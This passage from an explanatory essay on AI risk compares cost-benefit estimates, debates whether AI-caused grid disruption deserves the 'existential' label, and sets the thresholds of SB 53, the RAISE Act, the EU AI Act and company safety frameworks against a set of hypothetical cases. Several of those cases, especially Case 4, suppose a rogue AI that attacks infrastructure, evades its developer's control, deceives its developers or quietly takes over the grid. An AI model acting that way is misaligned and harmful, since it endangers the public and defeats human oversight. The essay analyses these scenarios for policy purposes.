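- An average American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
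- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is an estimate based on judgment, but on the cautious figures, the measures would still pay for themselves if they achieved a little over 0.06 points.

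Shulman and Thornley think that the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that followed it strictly might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed refuges for people trained to restart civilization, and voters would not accept that. They expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would also let governments fund refuges as far as citizens were willing to pay for them. A defender of longtermism could reply that a government can give future generations extra weight without following the argument strictly. The two positions may lead to similar policies.

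Protecting the grid is not one of the main measures on their list, so it needs its own analysis, which can be done without deciding whether Case 1 is existential. Suppose Case 1 happened in the United States and killed 5,000 to 15,000 people. At $11.8 million per life, the Department of Transportation's main figure, the deaths would cost $59 billion to $177 billion, on top of the $100 billion of economic damage. If the chance of such a blackout were 1 percent a year (an invented figure), eliminating that risk would be worth about $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion a year.

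The method works badly for Case 4, because knowing the value of a life doesn't help much in estimating what people would pay to keep control over their own society. The philosophical question is harder to avoid in that case.

### The case for a broad label and for a narrow one

Supporters of calling infrastructure disruption existential could argue that the word gets attention. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 explainer, lists a cyberattack that cripples humanity's infrastructure among the things a rogue AI might do. It also says that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. A broad label lets people discuss all of these dangers together.

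It is less clear that the attention leads to action. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on communicating AI risk, messages centered on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization, and people become more concerned when they hear about more immediate harms such as disruption to employment. If so, campaigners might do better to describe a week without water or phones.

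A broad label could also encourage precaution. Grey and Segerie argue that existential risks call for prevention because nobody can learn from a mistake that ends humanity. This reasoning is weaker for Case 2, since survivors could learn from it, but a disaster that might kill billions is worth preventing whether or not it is called existential.

Uncertainty about recovery is a better argument. Bostrom observes that when an analysis finds a very small risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose researchers conclude that a collapse like Case 2 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being permanent. If there is a 5 percent chance that their analysis has a serious flaw, and a 10 percent chance of permanence if it does, the overall chance is about 0.5 percent, roughly 50 times their estimate. The evidence on recovery comes from a few researchers, who had no real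 examples to study, so a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw may be too low.

However, this is a reason to raise the estimate, which an analyst can do without changing the definition. A narrow label keeps visible the difference between a 0.5 percent and a 50 percent chance of permanent loss. It may also protect credibility. If officials called Case 1 existential and everyone had power again a week later, people might take the next warning less seriously.

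The remedies also differ. Spare transformers would help in Cases 1 and 2, but would not by themselves end an AI system's control in Cases 3 and 4. If all four cases had the same label, a government might buy transformers and believe it had dealt with the existential part of the problem. The narrow label therefore seems better, as long as people don't take "not existential" to mean "not urgent".

### Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

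Some critics would prefer much less talk of existential risk because they worry that distant disasters take attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

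The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of comparisons, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

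The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget present harms. They can't show what years of coverage do, or whether governments and foundations shift money from present harms to existential risk, as many critics fear. The two concerns overlap in infrastructure. A water utility that replaces weak passwords is safer from today's criminals and would also be a harder target for a rogue AI.

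### Thresholds in law and company policy

Every law and company policy discussed here can apply to harm short of an existential catastrophe. Legislators and companies revise these texts often, so later versions may differ.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without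 meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The estimated deaths in Case 1 are 100 to 300 times the threshold, but whether the law applies also depends on the cause. The blackout would qualify if an AI agent carried out the attack alone. It would seem to fall outside all three kinds if hackers used a model to plan the attack but kept control throughout, or if the cause was a bad demand forecast by a utility's software. The method of counting deaths also matters. If a rogue AI had caused the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the eight official deaths would not have met the threshold on their own, but the 167 estimated excess deaths would have exceeded it.

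New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, setting the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the bill set a narrower standard of liability, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

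The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, among other harms. A utility's forecasting error could therefore count. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to submit a first report within two days if their model is involved in such a disruption, compared with ten days for a death. It also calls for them to assess the risks of large cyberattacks and loss of control before any incident occurs.

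AI companies have set higher thresholds. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses almost the same figures for "severe harm". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 instead describes abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as giving attackers substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks.

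| Text | Threshold | Does Case 1 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, if the AI attacked without meaningful human oversight or evaded control |
| New York RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Yes, if the AI acted without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime for a person |
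| EU AI Act (2024) and code of practice (2025) | One death, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, among other harms | Yes, because of the deaths |
| Anthropic (2023) | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes by deaths, if the AI directly caused them |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes by deaths; $100 billion falls just short |
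| Google DeepMind (2025) | An ability that could lead to severe harm | Probably, if the model gave the attackers substantial help |

The word "catastrophe" covers a very wide range of harm. California's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, Grey and Segerie's is harm to about a tenth of the world's population, and Shulman and Thornley's is 5 billion deaths. GovAI's preferred threshold of $10 billion in damage is near the low end. Low thresholds make sense in law because companies must be able to recognize and report an event while regulators still have time to prevent something worse.

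### "Irreversible" and "permanent"

The AI Act's phrase about irreversible disruption is worded much like the philosophers' definitions, but it concerns particular infrastructure rather than humanity's future. The Act does not define "irreversible". On a natural reading, it could cover an attack that wrecked a town's main transformer beyond repair, even though the utility would replace it and restore full power within about three years. By the philosophers' standard, even a thousand-year dark age could count as temporary if humanity later recovered.

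In Case 1 the power returns after a week, so the clause on infrastructure, read strictly, might not cover a blackout affecting 100 million people unless it also destroyed equipment or data that nobody could restore. The blackout would still be a serious incident because people died. The reporting deadline also limits what a company can judge. In two days it can find out whether a transformer is beyond repair, but not whether a civilization will recover.

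Case 4 could be existential, but it meets almost none of these thresholds because it involves no deaths, property damage or interruption of service. California requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and the EU code calls for them to assess loss of control in advance. Either rule might apply if an AI system seized the grid by stealth, but neither would necessarily apply if hundreds of utilities handed over control through separate, lawful contracts.
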